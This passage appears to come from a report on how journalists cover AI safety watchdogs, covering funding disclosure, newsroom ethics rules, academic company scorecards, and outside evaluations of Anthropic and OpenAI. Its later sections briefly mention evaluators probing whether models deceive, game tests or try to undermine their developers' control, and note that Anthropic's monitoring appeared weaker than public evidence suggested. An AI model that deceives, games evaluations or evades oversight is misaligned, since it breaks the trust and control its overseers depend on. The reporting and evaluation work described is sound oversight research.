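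The fellows' published work gives these replies some support. Tani found that it included real scoops, some stories favourable to AI, and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. That range makes it less likely that a donor was buying hostile coverage of OpenAI alone.

People from Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company declined to discuss the fellowships on the record. News organisations that expect AI companies to explain themselves should be able to say who pays their own reporters, and these newsrooms would have had a stronger case if they had made it openly.

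#### Did fellows write the stories about ratings?

The NBC story was about the subpoenas, and Tani doesn't link a fellow to any of the stories about a rating, a change log or the OpenAI Files. But TIME, which covered SaferAI's ratings twice, had hosted four fellows by December 2025, and The Verge had hosted several. Readers could reasonably wonder about both outlets, though hosting a fellow doesn't mean that the fellow wrote a particular story. Semafor published none of its fellow's work, so the fellow can't have written its item on SaferAI.

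When a Tarbell fellow writes about a group that shares a funder with Tarbell, the newsroom can easily prevent the doubt by naming that funder in one line under the article. The name should be included because few readers will know who funds Tarbell.

Tarbell publishes Transformer, the newsletter that reported the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, and Coefficient Giving is the newsletter's main funder. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises to disclose the relationship whenever the newsletter reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. It also tells readers that Transformer covers AI on the assumption that the technology might transform society and pose serious risks. The rule doesn't make clear whether "our funders" includes organisations that fund Tarbell but not the newsletter directly, which would matter for a story about the Future of Life Institute.

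### Money on the other side

Tarbell has since become a bigger donor to journalism and plans to spend $10 million by the end of 2027. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the centre as "close to the AI safety movement". Its first grant is $480,000 for an NPR video podcast, *Machine Gods*, and another NPR project will get $250,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

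In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) calculated that OpenAI had distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms over the previous few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, disclosed that two organisations that pass on OpenAI's money are occasional clients of his. He doesn't think newsrooms should refuse the money. He argues that if they start choosing donors by their politics, they appear to endorse the donors they accept, and people may doubt whether they can cover those they reject fairly.

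One of those two clients is the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI promised another $10 million for Lenfest's AI fellowships in September 2026, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's products. These fellowships help newsrooms use AI, while Tarbell's pay people to report on it. The conflict of interest is at least as direct, because the newsrooms cover OpenAI. OpenAI's support for Lenfest evidently didn't stop The Philadelphia Inquirer, which Lenfest owns, from running a story in 2025 on the AI companies' poor grades in the safety index.

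*OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported that OpenAI executives were calling for federal safety rules in October 2026 while a political group that the company's president had helped to fund was spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions. The Midas Project's entire income for 2024 was tiny by comparison. That doesn't excuse it from disclosing its donors, but reporters who examine the watchdogs' money and ignore the company's give readers a distorted picture.

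### Who paid, and whether the claim is true

A donor's identity doesn't change the contents of a document. xAI promised to update its draft safety framework within three months and took six, which would be true even if OpenAI had paid someone to track the deadline. When a claim depends on public text, a reporter should use the available time to read the text and can cover the funding in a clause.

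Funding matters more when readers have to trust someone's judgement. The Future of Life Institute chooses what its index measures, and the OpenAI Files chose which stories to include and which confidential sources to believe. In such cases a donor's interests are a reason to check for omissions, but they aren't evidence of any.

The same standard has to apply to companies. OpenAI had a far larger financial interest in defending its restructuring than any known donor to the Midas Project had in attacking it. A reader who discounts Johnston's claims because of who might have paid him should discount OpenAI's press statements at least as much, and then look at the evidence.

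OpenAI had a legitimate complaint that NBC's story did not disclose who paid the reporter, and NBC corrected the omission. But the reporter's funding had no bearing on whether the subpoenas existed, and Kwon himself published two of them.

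## How newsrooms and scholars check this kind of material

News organisations had rules for handling sources with a stake in a story long before anyone tracked AI companies' safety promises. In its *Handbook of Journalism*, Reuters tells reporters to give a source for every statement that isn't an established fact or clearly in the public domain. Reuters prefers named sources because they take responsibility for what they say, but accepts that it remains liable for accuracy and balance. A reporter who attributes a claim to the Midas Project therefore still has to check it.

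The 2019 edition of the BBC's *Editorial Guidelines* was more explicit about disclosing interests. It warned journalists not to assume that academics, researchers, charities or think tanks are unbiased, and asked them to tell the audience about contributors' affiliations, funding and viewpoints when relevant. The Independent isn't bound by the BBC's rules, but by that standard it should have told readers that Stuart Russell had helped grade the companies he was criticising.

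The BBC also presumes that anyone a programme accuses of wrongdoing or incompetence should get a fair chance to answer. The Associated Press's *News Values and Principles* requires reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story may portray negatively and to allow a reasonable time for a reply. If they fail, the story must explain what they tried. An F for safety is a negative portrayal. TIME's 2024 story on SaferAI's ratings, which mentioned no attempt to get replies, would have fallen short of AP's rule.

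AP's guidance on opinion polls comes closest to covering ratings. Under it, reporters should state who conducted and paid for a poll, and examine its sample and question wording. For a safety rating, the equivalent is to ask who funds the rater, how it chose the companies and what exactly earns a company a high score.

Editors can enforce rules about seeking comment more easily than rules about accuracy, because they can ask to see the email to a press office but have no quick way to tell whether a reporter read a safety framework properly. This may be why several stories about watchdogs' claims include a company's answer but show no sign that anyone opened the disputed document.

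### How often reporters check what they are given

The best-known evidence on this is a Cardiff University study, *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008). It covered 2,207 domestic news stories from five British newspapers (the Guardian, The Times, The Independent, The Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail) and 402 radio and television items, all from two separate weeks in spring 2006. The researchers looked for press releases and news agency copy on the same subjects and compared them with what the outlets had published.

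They found that 60% of the newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from such material. Press releases and other publicity material accounted for 19%. The journalist Nick Davies, who commissioned the research, reported in *Flat Earth News* (2008) that 70% of stories that depended on a specific factual claim showed no corroboration of it, and only 12% showed that the reporter had checked it thoroughly. The researchers attributed much of this to workload, since newspaper journalists were filling about three times as much space as twenty years earlier.

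These percentages don't measure how often AI reporters check a watchdog's claims. The Cardiff team studied whole weeks of general news, while this report compares a small selection of stories on AI watchdogs, which there is no reason to think is representative. The Cardiff figure of 60% also includes agency copy, which agency reporters may have checked. A broadcaster that runs AFP's story on the AI Safety Index is relying on supplied material, for example, but AFP had at least asked Mistral about the grade.

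The point about workload probably carries over, because a reporter covering several model releases in a month has little time to read a long safety framework. But the framework is online, while a British reporter in 2006 often had to find a witness or an unpublished figure to check a press release about crime or health.

The Cardiff researchers also found that businesses supplied the largest share of the publicity material they traced, while charities and campaign groups supplied only about a tenth. AI companies supply reporters with material too, including launch announcements and system cards. A newsroom that closely examines the Midas Project's press releases but copies benchmark scores from OpenAI's overlooks the larger problem.

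Research on nonprofits as news sources mostly concerns human rights and humanitarian groups. Thrall, Stecula and Sweet (2014), in *May We Have Your Attention Please?*, studied some 250 human rights groups and found that a few large ones got most of the news coverage. Coverage of AI ratings fits that pattern, since the Future of Life Institute gets far more than SaferAI or AI Lab Watch. Powers (2018) argues in *NGOs as Newsmakers* that NGOs keep pursuing mainstream coverage partly because donors and officials notice it. A watchdog may therefore want a story for reasons that have little to do with changing the company it is about.

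The closest precedent for the AI ratings is the Corporate Accountability Index, in which the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* summarises a study of the index by Kogen (2024), who reviewed the group's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the 2018 index had given campaigners information that was legible, newsworthy and flexible. These qualities make a rating useful to a movement even if some of the scores are wrong.

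### Two academic scorecards

Two academic projects also score AI companies from public evidence, and both publish much more of their working than a news story could. In one study, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on what they disclose about their models.

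| | White House commitments study | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do a company's publications show that it kept its promises? | Does the company disclose specific facts about its model? |
| Criteria | 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the commitments | 100 yes-or-no indicators |
| Evidence | Company publications up to the end of 2024; no leaks, news reports or outside analysis | Company disclosures, including reports that companies prepare for the index |
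| Company replies | Count only if the company publishes the information | Companies could contest draft scores in the first edition |
| Published reasons | A justification and references for each of 480 scores | Quoted evidence, a reason and the scoring rule for each indicator |

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures about its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI gets a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. It gets no point for disclosing which of seven methods it used to acquire training data. OpenAI had written that it used public information, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers, which the scorers found unclear. That seems a little harsh, but readers can disagree with the score because the report shows OpenAI's sentence, the rule and a sample of an acceptable answer.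 OpenAI gets only one of the first 28 points, which cover training data, computing power and environmental costs.

Stanford's index has also handled company replies well. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers sent ten companies their draft scores and considered their objections. For the second, in 2024, they asked companies to prepare reports, and some companies included information they had never published. Anyone can check a report like this, so it is more useful to a reporter than a company's statement that a rating overlooks its efforts.

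In the White House study, two people scored every indicator independently, and all four researchers discussed any disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time on a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, one indicator out of 30, is too small to make much of when the scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of all the scores.

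The rules also produce some odd results. A company that makes no audio or image models can get all four points for labelling AI-generated media, because it has nothing to label. Apple makes such models, got none of those points and came last with four points overall. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers explain that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory, but a reader who saw only "Protect children: 1" would get the wrong idea.

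The published detail also helps catch the researchers' own mistakes. The paper gives the average score as 54% in one place and 53.3% in another, while the published abstract gives 52%. The company scores listed in the paper average 52.5%. The paper also gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%, for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The higher figure is impossible because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five satisfied more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 21%. None of these errors affects the ranking, but without the separate scores a reporter would have had to guess which number to print.

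The two projects are not fully independent, since Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both, and the White House study took its method from the Stanford index.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review examined the White House commitments before Wang and colleagues did. On the commitments' first anniversary, in 2024, she asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. Six replied, and she also got comments from outside researchers. Wang and colleagues say her findings largely agree with theirs, although she relied on companies' brief answers and they relied on published documents. Her story is a good model for a newsroom that doesn't have months to produce 480 scores.

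### What outsiders can't see

In the White House study, a zero means the researchers didn't find enough evidence that a company had kept part of a promise. The company may have kept it without telling anyone. This matters most for the protection of model weights, because a company that described its defences in detail could help thieves. The Stanford index avoids the problem by measuring disclosure itself, so a company that says nothing about its training data has failed the test. But a high score there, like one from SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute, doesn't show that a model is safe.

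In a pilot in early 2026, AI companies gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved. It described the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It found the evidence in the report itself inadequate. For example, Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about the model and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A reporter who wrote only that an outside evaluator had agreed with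 Anthropic would have left out METR's criticism of the evidence.

The clearest difference between public and private evidence came in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, which no scorecard based on published documents could have shown.

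This finding required surprisingly little access. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing. It had announced a few days earlier that it was giving six METR staff much deeper access, which Abdullahi (2026) covered for the trade press in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. The October review did not come from that arrangement, so a story that combined the two would be wrong.

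METR had much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

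Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is a good way to handle redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't examine a redacted chart the way a reporter can open both versions of a deleted web page.

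The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on this subject. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, but the public one sounds much more certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

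Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test because its training taught it to game the test. An evaluator working inside the company would still face both difficulties.

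### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce immediately made clear that its access was narrower than Altman had promised, describing it in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

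Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. That restriction is serious because the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, not a released product. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

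Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

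The rule on employees gives OpenAI considerable control over what the public learns from its staff. The rule is partly defensible because an employee may be mistaken and it is easier to hold the company to a formal answer. But journalists routinely publish what insiders tell them without waiting for the company to confirm it, so a newspaper could print something that Apollo had heard first but couldn't report.

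Goodfire's work is different again, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. A reporter who calls all four organisations independent auditors would be using the term loosely for Goodfire.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't already approved. The reporter also used the terms that Apollo had published, which gave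 readers evidence beyond one critic's opinion and the company's reply.

Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, so its report can't appear before 2027. Transluce has promised to state in the report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.
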